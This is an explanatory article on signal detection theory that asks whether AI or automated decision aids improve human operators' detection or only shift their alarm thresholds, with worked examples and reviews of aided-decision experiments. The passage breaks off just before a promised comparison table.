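# Does AI decision support improve operators' detection or only move their alarm thresholds?

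## What is an alarm threshold, and how does it differ from the ability to detect?

A radar operator who sees a faint mark on the screen has to decide whether it is an aircraft, weather or electrical noise in the receiver. Radiologists reading mammograms, security officers looking at X-ray images of luggage and plant operators watching warning lights also have to decide from unclear evidence whether to report something or let it pass. Many of them now have help from an automated system, often an AI system, that gives its own verdict. This help could make people better at telling aircraft from weather or noise. Or it could only change how readily they raise the alarm. If they raise it more readily, they catch more aircraft but also send up fighters needlessly more often, and raising it less readily has the opposite result. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions under uncertainty,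 gives researchers a way to measure the two effects separately.

The standard example comes from the Second World War. Hanover College's *Signal Detection Theory*, a teaching page for students, describes an operator, often alone on the south coast of Britain, watching a round screen on which a sweeping line left briefly glowing dots behind it. Some dots were enemy aircraft and some were strays. If the operator reported aircraft, the nearest air base launched planes to intercept them. There were four possible outcomes:

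- A *hit*: there were aircraft and the operator reported them. The defenders might meet the attackers before they reached land.
- A *miss*: there were aircraft and the operator let them pass. The attackers reached their target, and perhaps caught the defending planes on the ground.
- A *false alarm*: there were no aircraft but the operator reported some. The flight wasted scarce fuel and tired the pilots.
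- A *correct rejection*: there were no aircraft and the operator stayed silent. Crews and planes got their rest.

Suppose two operators, Ames and Boyd, each see 100 marks from real aircraft and 100 stray marks. Ames reports 60 of the aircraft and 11 of the strays. Boyd reports 89 of the aircraft and 40 of the strays. Boyd does better on hits and Ames does better on false alarms, but they may be equally good at telling aircraft from strays. The difference may be that Boyd reports a mark on weaker evidence than Ames does.

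Two rates are enough to describe an operator's performance. The *hit rate* is the share of signals (such as an aircraft, a cancer or a fault) that the operator reports, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of noise cases (no aircraft, no cancer or no fault) that the operator reports as signals. The rates of misses and correct rejections add no information, since an operator who reports 60 per cent of signals must miss the other 40 per cent.

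### Evidence and the cut-off

The theory simplifies by treating everything the operator notices about a mark, such as its brightness or how it persists from one sweep to the next, as a single amount of evidence for an aircraft. Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of someone peering down a foggy street at night, who combines a sound like footsteps, a faint outline and a trace of perfume into one impression of whether somebody is there. That impression varies even when the truth does not, because the fog thickens and thins and the nervous system responds slightly differently each time to the same image. In the same way, a stray mark sometimes gives the operator strong evidence for an aircraft, and a real aircraft sometimes gives very little.

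Suppose a researcher could record the evidence from thousands of stray marks and plot how often each amount occurs. In the standard version of the theory, the plot is a normal distribution, which is a symmetrical hump. Marks from aircraft form a second hump of the same width, further to the right because aircraft produce more evidence on average. The job is difficult because the two humps overlap, so the same amount of evidence could have come from either source.

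The operator therefore needs a rule, and the simplest is to report every mark whose evidence exceeds a set amount. That amount is the alarm threshold, technically called the *criterion*. The hit rate is the share of the aircraft hump to the right of the criterion, and the false alarm rate is the share of the noise hump to the right of it. Moving the criterion to the left raises both rates, and moving it to the right lowers both. A *liberal* criterion requires little evidence for an alarm and a *conservative* one requires much, but switching between them can't give more hits together with fewer false alarms. That happens only if the humps move apart. The distance between them is the operator's *sensitivity*, which is how well he or she tells signal from noise, regardless of how readily he or she reports.

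"Sensitivity" has a different meaning in medicine, where doctors use it for the hit rate and use "specificity" for one minus the false alarm rate. By that definition, Boyd has a sensitivity of 89 per cent and Ames has one of 60 per cent, even if they tell aircraft from clutter equally well and so have the same sensitivity in signal detection theory.

### Measuring sensitivity and criterion

Nobody can see the humps, but a researcher can work out their separation from the two rates. The tool is the function *z*, which any spreadsheet contains. It turns a proportion into a position on a normal distribution, in standard deviations from the middle: *z*(0.50) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. With H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate, sensitivity (written d′, "d-prime") and criterion (c) are

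d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The reasoning behind the first formula is short. The cut-off lies z(H) standard deviations to the left of the centre of the signal hump, and −z(F) standard deviations to the right of the centre of the noise hump. Add the two distances and the result is the gap between the centres. The second formula gives the position of the cut-off relative to the point halfway between the humps. A c of zero puts it exactly there. Positive values are conservative and negative values liberal. (Landy counts the criterion from the centre of the noise hump instead; subtracting d′/2 turns that figure into the c used here.)

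Add a third invented operator, Cole, who reports 78 of the 100 aircraft and only 4 of the 100 strays.

| Operator | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.25 | −1.23 | 1.48 | 0.49 |
| Boyd | 0.89 | 0.40 | 1.23 | −0.25 | 1.48 | −0.49 |
| Cole | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.77 | −1.75 | 2.52 | 0.49 |

Ames and Boyd differ only in criterion, while Cole has the same criterion as Ames but higher sensitivity. Ranking the three by hit rate alone would put Boyd first and Cole second, even though Cole is the most sensitive.

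Overall accuracy also fails to separate the ability to detect from the alarm threshold. On the test with equal numbers of aircraft and strays, Ames and Boyd each judge 149 of 200 marks correctly. If aircraft cause only one mark in ten, as might happen on a quiet night, Ames is right about 86 per cent of the time and Boyd about 63 per cent, although neither's ability or threshold has changed. Both score lower than an operator who never reports anything, who would be right 90 per cent of the time.

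The calculation fails if an operator raises no false alarms or catches every signal, because *z* is then infinite. Landy explains that the usual fix is to add half a case to each count, either in the affected row or in all four cells of the table. A more basic limit is that the measures assume two normal distributions of equal width and a world that divides cleanly into signal and noise. Szalma and Hancock, in *A Signal Improvement to Signal Detection Analysis*, mention a letter opener in a suitcase, a sharp-edged, oblong metal object that is harmless as far as anyone knows but still somewhat like a weapon.

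### From radar to psychology

Engineers worked out much of this while trying to find the weakest radar echo an observer could detect. In *Threshold Signals*, Lawson and Uhlenbeck (1950) reported the wartime work of the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They used the example of a galvanometer, an instrument in which a small current turns a mirror. Heat makes the mirror jitter, which can hide a very small current, but an observer with unlimited time could average the jitter away. Noise limits detection only when time is short, and the observer can then only make what they called "a guess or a bet".

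Lawson and his coworkers put an echo at one of six positions on a radar display, moved it at random every few seconds, and had the observer guess where it was. They then plotted the share of correct guesses against the strength of the echo. Because the observer had to name a position every time and could not stay silent when unsure, the results depended on how well the observer could see the echo and hardly at all on caution. The "threshold" in the book's title is therefore the weakest signal an observer can detect, which is a matter of sensitivity and has nothing to do with the alarm threshold.

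Lawson and Uhlenbeck also described an "ideal observer", who makes the best possible bet from the evidence. In their simplest case, a signal is present on half of the trials. The ideal observer compares how probable the evidence would be with and without a signal, and chooses the possibility that makes the evidence more probable. They remarked that this was practically the same as the theory of hypothesis testing developed by the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson.

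Signal detection theory took its present form in the 1950s at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group. Acoustics Today (2021) credits Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall with the mathematics of ideal detectors, and Spike Tanner with applying it to human perception. John Swets and David Green then developed it into a general theory of how people detect sights and sounds. Swets later played a large part in bringing it into medical diagnosis, according to *John Swets*, an award citation from the Association for Psychological Science.

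If a tone sounds on every trial of a hearing test, a listener who always answers "yes" gets a perfect score, even if they are deaf. Psychologists therefore leave the tone out of some trials and count the "yes" answers on those as well, a method that *Applications of Two-Parameter Decision Theories in Psychology* (Galanter, 1978) describes in detail. With both counts, the experimenter can start to separate what people hear from how willing they are to say they heard it.

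### The ROC curve

Galanter next introduces payments. One scheme gives the listener a dollar for each hit and a small fine for each false alarm. Another gives ten cents for a hit and takes away a dollar for a false alarm. The tone is equally faint under both, but people say "yes" far more often under the first scheme, whether or not there is a tone, so hits and false alarms rise together. Galanter plotted hit rates against false alarm rates from a 1967 experiment that varied the payoffs and, in some conditions, the proportion of trials with a tone, and the points trace a single curve.

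The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots the hit rate on the vertical axis against the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis. An operator who almost never raises the alarm is near the lower left corner. As the criterion becomes more liberal, the operator moves up and to the right, reaching the upper right corner when they report everything. An operator who cannot tell signal from noise moves along the straight diagonal between these corners. The greater the sensitivity, the more the curve bulges towards the upper left corner, where the operator detects every signal with no false alarms.

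Ames and Boyd are on the same curve, so either could match the other's results just by becoming more or less cautious. Cole is on a higher curve. If Cole raised alarms readily enough to match Boyd's 89 hits in 100, Cole would have about 10 false alarms in 100, compared with Boyd's 40. An aid improves detection only if it moves its users to a higher curve. If it only moves them along the curve they were already on, telling them to be more or less cautious would have worked as well.

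Researchers can trace the curve without payments by asking observers to rate their confidence on each case, for example from 1 ("sure there is no signal") to 5 ("sure there is one"). They then count only the 5s as alarms, then the 4s and 5s, and so on, which yields four points on the curve from one session. They often summarise the curve by the *area under the curve*, which runs from 0.5 for pure guessing to 1 for perfect detection. Landy proves that this area equals the probability that an observer, shown one signal and one noise case together, correctly picks the signal. The area is 0.85 for Ames and Boyd and 0.96 for Cole.

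### Where the threshold ought to be

The point an operator should choose on their curve depends on two things the curve does not show. The first is the *base rate*, the share of all cases that are real signals, which doctors call prevalence. The second is how much harm each kind of error does.

The derivation, which Landy sets out in full, begins from the idea that the operator should raise the alarm whenever the alarm is worth more on average than silence. If there is a signal, the alarm gains the difference between a hit and a miss; call this the cost of a miss. If there is only noise, the alarm loses the difference between a correct rejection and a false alarm; call this the cost of a false alarm. Each has to count in proportion to its probability, given the evidence. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then turns the condition into the following, where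 p is the base rate. Raise the alarm when

P(evidence if signal) / P(evidence if noise) > [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

The left side is the *likelihood ratio*. It expresses how many times more probable the evidence is with a signal than without one. On the graph of the two humps it is the height of the signal hump divided by the height of the noise hump, and it grows steadily from left to right, so that a cut-off on the likelihood ratio is also a cut-off on the amount of evidence. The right side is the best value for that cut-off, usually written β. To convert it into the criterion c, take its natural logarithm and divide by d′:

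best c = ln(β) / d′

When half the cases contain signals and both errors cost the same, β is 1 and the best c is 0, the threshold of Lawson and Uhlenbeck's ideal observer. If aircraft cause only one mark in ten and both errors still cost the same, β is 9, and the best c for someone with the eyesight of Ames or Boyd is about 1.5, which is very conservative. This operator would report only 23 aircraft in 100. That is the correct policy for those costs, because strays are so common that a more liberal operator would add more false alarms than hits. If a miss is instead fifty times as costly as a false alarm, β drops to 0.18 and the best c to about −1.2. The same operator should then report 97 aircraft in 100, along with 66 strays in 100.

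So the choice between Ames and Boyd depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. Out of 1,000 marks, 100 of them from aircraft, Ames would miss 40 aircraft and raise 99 false alarms, while Boyd would miss 11 and raise 360. Boyd would detect 29 more aircraft but raise 261 more false alarms, or nine for each additional aircraft. Boyd is the better operator to have on duty if a miss does more harm than nine false alarms, and Ames is better if it does less.

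A change of criterion is not in itself an error. An operator who hears that a raid is likely tonight and then reports fainter marks is right to do so because the base rate has gone up, even though the operator's ability to see them has not improved. Similarly, a fall in hits does not necessarily mean that an operator's ability to detect has declined. Hits tend to decline over a long watch, for example, and a researcher has to look at the false alarms too before deciding what has changed.

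Many real jobs give people reasons to set both a conservative and a liberal criterion. Landy's examples are the airport baggage screener and the radiologist. Bombs and tumours are rare, which calls for a conservative criterion, but missing one can be a disaster, which calls for a liberal one. People do not seem to be good at finding the balance. When experimenters change the base rate or the payoffs, observers typically move their criterion in the right direction, but not far enough according to the formula. Psychologists call this "conservatism", but the term here means adjusting too little, which can leave a person too liberal as easily as too cautious. Landy reports two possible explanations. People may work with distorted probabilities, or the formula may be wrong to assume that the evidence follows a normal distribution, and people may be doing the best they can with the evidence they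 have.

### Working with an aid

An *aid* is any automated or AI system that indicates to the operator whether a signal is present. Like a human observer, it has a sensitivity and a criterion, but its designers or owners set the criterion by choosing how much evidence triggers its alarm. The operator then makes one decision using two sources of evidence, the screen and the aid.

Researchers use three further terms for how people respond to an aid. *Compliance* is acting when the aid raises an alarm. *Reliance* is holding back when the aid stays silent. An operator can be high in compliance and low in reliance, for instance by checking every alarm promptly but continuing to search the screen when there is none. *Automation bias* is following an aid's wrong advice, or missing what it fails to flag, because one trusts the aid instead of checking for oneself.

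Only the last of these is a fault by definition. An alarm from a reasonably good aid makes a real signal more likely, much as the warning of a raid does, so an operator who then accepts fainter evidence may be setting the criterion correctly. From the outside, this can look the same as automation bias, because both operators report the mark that the aid flagged, and both raise a false alarm if the aid was wrong. The difference is that the operator who adjusted the criterion looked at the screen before reporting, while the operator with automation bias did not.

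## How should an operator's threshold move when an aid gives its verdict?

An alarm from an aid raises the probability that a signal is present. D. E. Robinson and Robert Sorkin built the *contingent criterion model* on this idea in 1985. According to Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, it became the most common account of how people work with a yes-or-no aid. In the model, the aid classifies the mark first. The operator sees the result, chooses an alarm threshold to suit it, and then judges the mark on the screen. The operator should accept weaker evidence than usual after an alarm and demand stronger evidence after silence. The operator therefore has two alarm thresholds, which together make up an *advice-dependent criterion*.

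### Two thresholds instead of one

Finding the best position for each threshold takes one change to the formula for an operator working alone: the probability of a signal given the aid's verdict replaces the base rate. If both kinds of error cost the same, the best cut-off on the likelihood ratio is

β = [1 − p(signal | advice)] / p(signal | advice)

where "advice" is either an alarm or silence. If the costs differ, the operator multiplies this by the same cost ratio as before, as Douer and Meyer (2019) do in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*. Bayes' rule gives an equivalent form that is easier to use, because it needs only the aid's hit rate and false alarm rate:

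β after an alarm = β alone × F(aid) / H(aid)

β after silence = β alone × [1 − F(aid)] / [1 − H(aid)]

The aid's two rates determine the ratio between these thresholds. Meyer and Kuchar (2020) point out in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* that neither the operator's sensitivity (d′) nor the costs of the errors affect this ratio. Sensitivity does affect the criterion c, which is the logarithm of β divided by d′. A less sensitive operator has to move c further, because it takes more of that operator's evidence to outweigh the same advice.

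An alarm and a silence need not move the operator's threshold by the same amount. Meyer and Kuchar give the example of an operator and an aid that each have a d′ of 1, in a task where half the cases are signals and a false alarm is half as bad as a miss. The aid has a liberal threshold. The operator's best c is −0.69 without the aid. It should move to −1.32 after an alarm and to 0.31 after silence, so silence has the larger effect. A liberal aid often flags noise but rarely misses a signal, so its silence is stronger evidence than its alarms.

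### A worked example

Dunn, a fourth invented operator, has a d′ of 1.5 and is working on a quiet night when aircraft cause one mark in ten. Misses and false alarms are equally bad. Dunn's aid has a d′ of 2 and a neutral threshold, so it flags 84.1 per cent of aircraft and 15.9 per cent of strays. In this example, the aid's errors are independent of Dunn's.

Without the aid, β is 9, as it was for Ames and Boyd at this base rate, and Dunn's best c is 1.46.

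If 100 of 1,000 marks are aircraft, the aid gives an alarm for 84 aircraft and 143 strays. After an alarm, a mark therefore has a 37 per cent chance of being an aircraft, so β is 1.70 and the best c is 0.35. The aid gives no alarm for the other 16 aircraft and 757 strays. Without an alarm, the chance is 2 per cent, β is 47.7 and the best c is 2.58. Dunn should stay slightly conservative even after an alarm, because most alarms are false.

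At any criterion *c*, the hit rate is Φ(d′/2 − c) and the false alarm rate is Φ(−d′/2 − c). Φ is the inverse of *z* and converts a position on the normal distribution into a proportion.

| Verdict of the aid | Dunn's best c | Dunn's hit rate | Dunn's false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Dunn works alone) | 1.46 | 0.2374 | 0.0134 |
| Alarm | 0.35 | 0.6544 | 0.1351 |
| Silence | 2.58 | 0.0339 | 0.0004 |

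To get the rates for the team, average the alarm and silence rows, weighting each by how often it occurs. Among aircraft the aid raises an alarm 84.1 per cent of the time, and among strays 15.9 per cent of the time. The formulas appear in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, the mathematical supplement to a 2025 experiment on diagnostic aids:

H(team) = H(aid) × H(after alarm) + [1 − H(aid)] × H(after silence)
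= 0.8413 × 0.6544 + 0.1587 × 0.0339 = 0.556

F(team) = F(aid) × F(after alarm) + [1 − F(aid)] × F(after silence)
= 0.1587 × 0.1351 + 0.8413 × 0.0004 = 0.022

The usual formulas then give a team sensitivity of 2.16 and an overall criterion of 0.94. Out of 1,000 marks, Dunn alone would catch 24 aircraft and raise 12 false alarms. With the aid, Dunn would catch 56 and raise 20, so total errors would fall from 88 to 64. Launching planes at every alarm from the aid, with nobody checking, would catch 84 aircraft but cause 143 false alarms.

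### Where the improvement comes from

Dunn's eyesight has not changed. Dunn's d′ is z(0.6544) − z(0.1351) = 1.5 among the marks the aid flagged, and it is also 1.5 among the marks it did not flag. The team does better because Dunn uses a lower threshold for the flagged marks, where aircraft are common, than for the others, where they are rare. Moving a threshold can therefore raise the team's sensitivity, as long as the advice that guides the movement is informative.

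People who say that an aid "improves detection" may mean any of three things. One is better perception. If the aid cleaned up the picture or showed Dunn where to look, the two humps of evidence would move apart and Dunn's own d′ would rise above 1.5, even within the flagged marks. Meyer and Kuchar mention one experiment whose results suggest that people see better after an alert, perhaps because they look more carefully. In the example, Dunn's own d′ stays at 1.5.

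The aid improves Dunn's team decisions. *Team sensitivity*, the d′ of the final decisions over all cases, rises from 1.5 to 2.16. For an air defence commander, this is as good as having an operator with better eyes, but it doesn't show whether the operator could cope if the aid broke down.

The claim may also rest on a uniform threshold shift alone. Suppose the aid's arrival makes Dunn nervous about missing aircraft, and Dunn becomes more liberal about every mark, whatever the aid's verdict. To catch 56 aircraft this way, Dunn would have to lower c to 0.61 and would raise 78 false alarms instead of 20. Hits would rise as much as they do with good use of the aid, but Dunn's sensitivity would still be 1.5.

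### The most an aid can add

Dunn's d′ of 1.5 and the aid's d′ of 2 do not add up to 3.5. O'Brien and Feldman, in *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks*, explain the addition with a right-angled triangle. Draw one d′ as one short side and the other d′ as the other, at a right angle because the two sources err independently. The long side is the d′ of the two combined:

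highest team d′ = √(d′operator² + d′aid²)

For Dunn and the aid this is √(2.25 + 4) = 2.5.

The triangle represents some fairly simple algebra. Suppose the aid displays its full evidence as a number, and the operator multiplies each source's evidence by a weight and adds the results. With weights a and b, the distance between the centres of the signal and noise humps for the total is a × d′operator + b × d′aid. Each hump has a width of √(a² + b²), since independent errors partly cancel. Separation divided by width is greatest when each weight is proportional to its source's sensitivity, where it equals the square root above. The rule extends to any number of sources. O'Brien and Feldman used it for a simulated control task with four gauges, each with a d′ of 0.649. Together the gauges had a d′ of 1.298, twice that of a single gauge, because the square root of four is two.

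An aid that gives only a yes or a no cannot reach this ceiling. A mark that barely triggers its alarm and a mark that could hardly be anything but an aircraft produce the same alarm. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best possible result with such an aid for many pairs of sensitivities, and found that a small correction to the formula fits nearly all of them:

best team d′ with a yes-or-no aid ≈ √(d′operator² + d′aid² − 0.3 × d′operator × d′aid)

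This gives 2.31 for Dunn, and an exact calculation for a base rate of 10 per cent gives 2.28. Both are higher than the 2.16 in the worked example because they apply when the designers have also chosen the aid's threshold to suit the team.

*Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) analyses that choice in settings such as flight decks and power plant control rooms, where an automatic monitor alerts a human one. Designers usually pick the threshold that gives the best balance of hits and false alarms for the monitor alone, but Sorkin and Woods showed that this is not the best threshold for the monitor and the person together. The same is true in Dunn's case. The aid alone makes the fewest errors, 70 in 1,000, at a c of 1.10, and with Dunn the team makes 62. Lowering the aid's threshold to about 0.6 raises the aid's own errors to 84 but cuts the team's to 59. This is because Dunn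 can reject many of the extra false alarms, but misses most of the aircraft that the aid misses. The gain is small, but Dunn has time to study every mark. Sorkin and Woods expected large gains from setting the aid's threshold with the operator's workload in mind.

Even a perfectly used aid often adds little. According to Meyer and Kuchar, an operator and an aid that each have a d′ of 1 reach a team d′ of about 1.3 at best. An aid with a d′ of 0.5 raises the same operator only to 1.08. With an aid whose d′ is 2, the team reaches 2.06, so the operator adds very little.

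### Simpler rules

An operator may not know the aid's hit rate and is unlikely to work out a logarithm during a raid. Bartlett and McCarley describe several simpler ways to combine an operator's judgment with an aid's verdict. The table applies them to Dunn and the same aid, but on a night when half the marks are aircraft, so that both can start from a neutral threshold.

| Rule | Team d′ |
|---|---|
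| Toss a coin whenever Dunn and the aid disagree | 1.74 |
| Follow the aid as often as it is right (84 per cent of the time) and Dunn's own judgement otherwise | 1.91 |
| Leave every decision to the more sensitive party, here the aid | 2.00 |
| Report the mark if either of them would | 2.19 |
| Report the mark only if both of them would | 2.19 |
| Move the threshold as the contingent criterion model prescribes | 2.27 |
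| Average the full evidence of both with equal weights | 2.47 |
| Average the full evidence with weights in proportion to sensitivity | 2.50 |

Tossing a coin to settle disagreements produces a worse result than the aid alone, because the less accurate partner wins half of them. On the quiet night, where Dunn's threshold is much more conservative than the aid's, it would even leave the team at 1.46, slightly below Dunn alone. Following the aid as often as it is right has a similar flaw, because Dunn would overrule it on a random 16 per cent of marks, whether they were glaring or barely visible. The contingent criterion model does better because it takes the strength of the operator's evidence into account. The operator overrules the aid's silence when a mark is bright enough and its alarm when a mark is poor enough.

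The team can report a mark if either the operator or the aid would report it, or only if both would. The two rules give the same sensitivity, 2.19, but under the first the team catches 96 per cent of aircraft and reports 35 per cent of strays, while under the second it catches 65 per cent of aircraft and reports 4 per cent of strays. Anyone who adopts either rule is therefore also choosing an alarm threshold for the team, perhaps without noticing.

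Equal weights work almost as well as the best weights here because Dunn and the aid have similar sensitivity. But if one party has less than about 41 per cent of the other's sensitivity, averaging the two equally gives a worse result than using the better one alone.

Operators are usually more liberal after an alarm than after silence, as the contingent criterion model predicts. Bartlett and McCarley warn that this doesn't show which rule people use, because any habit of agreeing with the aid has the same effect. If Dunn kept a single neutral threshold and tossed a coin at each disagreement, Dunn's measured c would still be −0.75 after alarms and 0.75 after silence. Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues found in *Leaving money on the table* (2025) that people's performance tends to fall well short of the model's optimum, and furthest short when the aid is most reliable and the task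 is hardest.

### When operator and aid make the same mistakes

All these figures assume that the aid and Dunn make independent errors, so that when a mark is a stray, whether the aid flags it has no bearing on how it looks to Dunn. This is often unrealistic. For example, a flock of birds can return an echo much like an aircraft's, and then both the aid and Dunn are likely to get it wrong. A disproportionate number of the flagged strays will therefore look like aircraft to Dunn too, and a second look will remove fewer of them than the figures suggest.

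If r is the correlation between the errors in the two sources' evidence, the ceiling for an aid that shares its full evidence becomes

highest team d′ = √[(d′operator² + d′aid² − 2r × d′operator × d′aid) / (1 − r²)]

A correlation of 0.3 between Dunn and the aid lowers the ceiling from 2.5 to 2.21, and a correlation of 0.5 lowers it to 2.08. At 0.75 the ceiling is 2.0, so Dunn adds nothing to the aid. (Above 0.75 the formula gives a gain again, but only by subtracting the operator's impression from the aid's, which a person could hardly do by eye.) If the aid tended to err in the opposite direction to Dunn, with a correlation of −0.3, the ceiling would rise to 2.97.

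Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, tested how overlap between the information a person and an alarm use affects detection. Participants watched a system for abnormal states with an automatic alarm's help while also doing a tracking task. The person and the alarm monitored separate information in some conditions, and information that partly overlapped or depended on the same source in others. The more the information overlapped, the lower the combined sensitivity of person and alarm. The alarm did not always help more than it hurt, especially where the overlap was greatest, and Elvers and Elrif thought those conditions were probably the closest to real life. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found a similar pattern in experiments on several tasks. Help from an AI system brought smaller gains on Amazon book reviews,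 where the AI's errors matched people's much more closely than on the other tasks. This evidence is weaker because the tasks also differed in other ways.

Correlation matters even more to someone who does not know how good the aid is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, studied this problem mathematically for people who predict a quantity, such as the result of an experiment, with advice from an AI system. If the person knows exactly how the AI's predictions relate to the truth, any information they do not already have is useful. If they know only that the predictions have at least some minimum relation to the truth, they can still be certain of reducing their average error when the AI's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with their own. They do this by giving a small weight to the part of the AI's prediction that they could not have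 predicted from their own judgement. When the errors are positively correlated, this is guaranteed to work only if the AI is good enough, or the person bad enough, to make up for the correlation.

Byun and Wilder then compared people's forecasts with those of large language models and found that the two groups' errors were positively correlated. Asking the models to focus on factors others might have missed weakened the correlation but did not consistently remove it. Forecasting a number is a different task from spotting an aircraft, but an operator with a new aid and no record of its errors faces much the same difficulty.

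### When an aid does harm

An aid cannot harm the decisions of an operator who gives it the right weight, because the right weight for a useless aid is zero, but the wrong weight can make decisions worse. Meyer and Kuchar measure an operator's weighting as the ratio of the distance between the operator's two thresholds to the ideal distance. The ratio is zero for an operator who ignores the aid and one for an operator who uses it ideally. An operator who trusts the aid far too much ends up repeating its verdicts.

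On the night when half the marks are aircraft, a poor aid with a d′ of 0.75 raises the team's d′ from 1.5 to 1.62 if Dunn uses it ideally. If Dunn sets the thresholds three times as far apart as they should be, the team's d′ falls to 1.32. That is worse than ignoring the aid, which would leave d′ at 1.5 and forgo only the gain of 0.12.

With a very good aid, the risk is instead that the operator relies on it too little. Suppose the operator has a d′ of 1 and the aid a d′ of 3. At best, the team barely exceeds the aid alone. If the operator moves the thresholds only half as far apart as they should be, team sensitivity falls to 2.74, below that of the aid alone, because the operator keeps overruling an aid that is nearly always right. Meyer and Kuchar conclude that when the operator and aid differ greatly in sensitivity, combining them helps only within a narrow range of trust, but when their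 sensitivities are similar, the operator can trust the aid somewhat too much or too little and the team still gains.

Douer and Meyer draw a related conclusion about responsibility. They measure a person's contribution by how uncertain the person's decision remains once the aid's output is known. When a person makes good use of an aid far more capable than they are, this contribution is small, even if the rules give the person the final say.

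None of these calculations includes the operator's effort. Meyer and Kuchar note that an aid that doesn't improve detection may still be worth installing if it lets the operator do the same work with less strain, or helps an experienced operator keep track of the wider situation. An aid can also add to the workload.

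## What do people do with an aid's advice in controlled experiments?

Bartlett and McCarley gave people an unusually good chance to use an aid well. Their 113 participants, from Flinders University in South Australia, judged whether images of tiny blue and orange dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. Each dot had a 52 per cent chance of being orange in a mostly orange image and a 48 per cent chance in a mostly blue one, so hardly anyone could get every image right. The cover story was that the images were mineral samples and the aid was a chemical test. The aid was actually a random number generator with a d′ of 3 and a neutral threshold, which made it right 93 per cent of the time. Its errors did not depend on how an image looked, so they were independent of the participants' errors.

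The instructions included the 93 per cent figure and allowed participants to disagree with the aid whenever they wished. On trials with the aid, its verdict appeared for one second, followed by the image, which stayed until the participant answered. The screen then showed whether the answer was correct. Participants practised on 50 images alone and 50 with the aid, then judged 100 of each in the test trials. In the first experiment (40 people), the verdict came with a number for the strength of the aid's evidence, as in "Orange 2.14". The second (37 people) omitted the number. The third (36 people) restored it, and participants gained five points for each right answer and lost five for each wrong one.

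The table counts orange as the signal.

| Experiment | Hit rate alone | Hit rate with aid | False alarm rate alone | False alarm rate with aid | Gain in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: verdict and number | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| 2: verdict only | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 3: verdict, number and points | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.58 |

Hits rose and false alarms fell. A uniform change of threshold would have moved both in the same direction, so the aid raised the team's sensitivity. Participants' accuracy rose from about 84 per cent of images to about 90 per cent, but the aid was right 93 per cent of the time, so on average they would have done better to copy its answer every time.

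### Half the best shift

The participants adjusted their thresholds to the advice, setting them about 1.3 lower when the aid had said "orange" than when it had said "blue". Bartlett and McCarley fitted the contingent criterion model to all three experiments together and estimated the two thresholds at −0.54 and 0.60. The best positions were −1.19 and 1.19, so people moved their thresholds in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have.

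As a result, they gained less than half of what the aid could offer. The best use of a yes-or-no verdict would have raised d′ by about 1.2, but the average gain was 0.54. Among simple rules for combining two judgements, following the aid on the same proportion of trials as it is right, and one's own judgement on the rest, came closest to the participants' scores. But that rule would have produced much larger threshold shifts than the participants showed, so they probably reached similar scores in some other way.

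The overall criterion hardly changed, because the more liberal threshold after "orange" and the more conservative one after "blue" cancelled out. It was about 0.1 without the aid and between 0 and 0.1 with it, calculated from the average rates in the table. A researcher who looked only at the overall figure would have concluded that the aid did not affect people's thresholds.

People gained no more from the aid in the two experiments that showed a number with the verdict than in the one that did not. Given how the aid worked, "Orange 2.14" meant that the odds of orange were more than 600 to 1, while "Orange 0.20" meant that they were less than 2 to 1. Participants could have made good use of the number by following the aid when it was high and trusting their own eyes when it was low. The comparison is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit, but participants who saw the number still had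 a d′ about 1.0 lower than the best weighting would have given them.

Bartlett and McCarley suspect that people ignored the number to save effort. Participants were also told only that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right. A separate study by Bartlett and McCarley, *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, found that changing the format of the advice did not help.

### Knives and faces

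Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, used a task more like searching luggage than the dot-sorting task was. People looked for a knife in coloured X-ray images of bags, again with an aid that was right 93 per cent of the time. Three experiments varied when the aid gave its advice, how certain the target was, and how often it appeared, but none of these made much difference. Performance was worse than with the dots, and closest to what people would achieve by tossing a coin whenever they disagreed with the aid.

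It is not clear why the more realistic task went worse. People looking for a knife may feel that they have either found it or not. If so, they would have little sense of weak evidence that an alarm could push over the threshold.

The same inefficiency appears when people compare faces. Carragher and Hancock ran five experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with advice from an automated facial recognition system. People with the advice consistently did worse than the system alone. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* and again found performance close to that of the least efficient rules. They note similar results for visual search, for telling sights or sounds apart, and for estimating numbers.

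### Better aids, less efficient use

In *Leaving money on the table* (online 2025, print 2026), Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues varied the accuracy of the aid and the difficulty of the task. Each of the 127 participants worked at one level of difficulty, both with an aid of one quality and without an aid. The shortfall was largest with the most reliable aid and on the hardest task, where advice is most valuable.

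This sounds perverse, but a simple habit can produce it. When half the cases are signals and the aid's threshold is neutral, the best distance of each of the operator's thresholds from the neutral point is

best shift = ln[accuracy of aid / (1 − accuracy of aid)] / d′operator

The best shift is therefore larger when the aid is better or the task is harder. The table compares a hypothetical operator who always makes the best shift with one who always shifts by 0.6 (roughly the shift made by the people judging dots), regardless of the aid or task.

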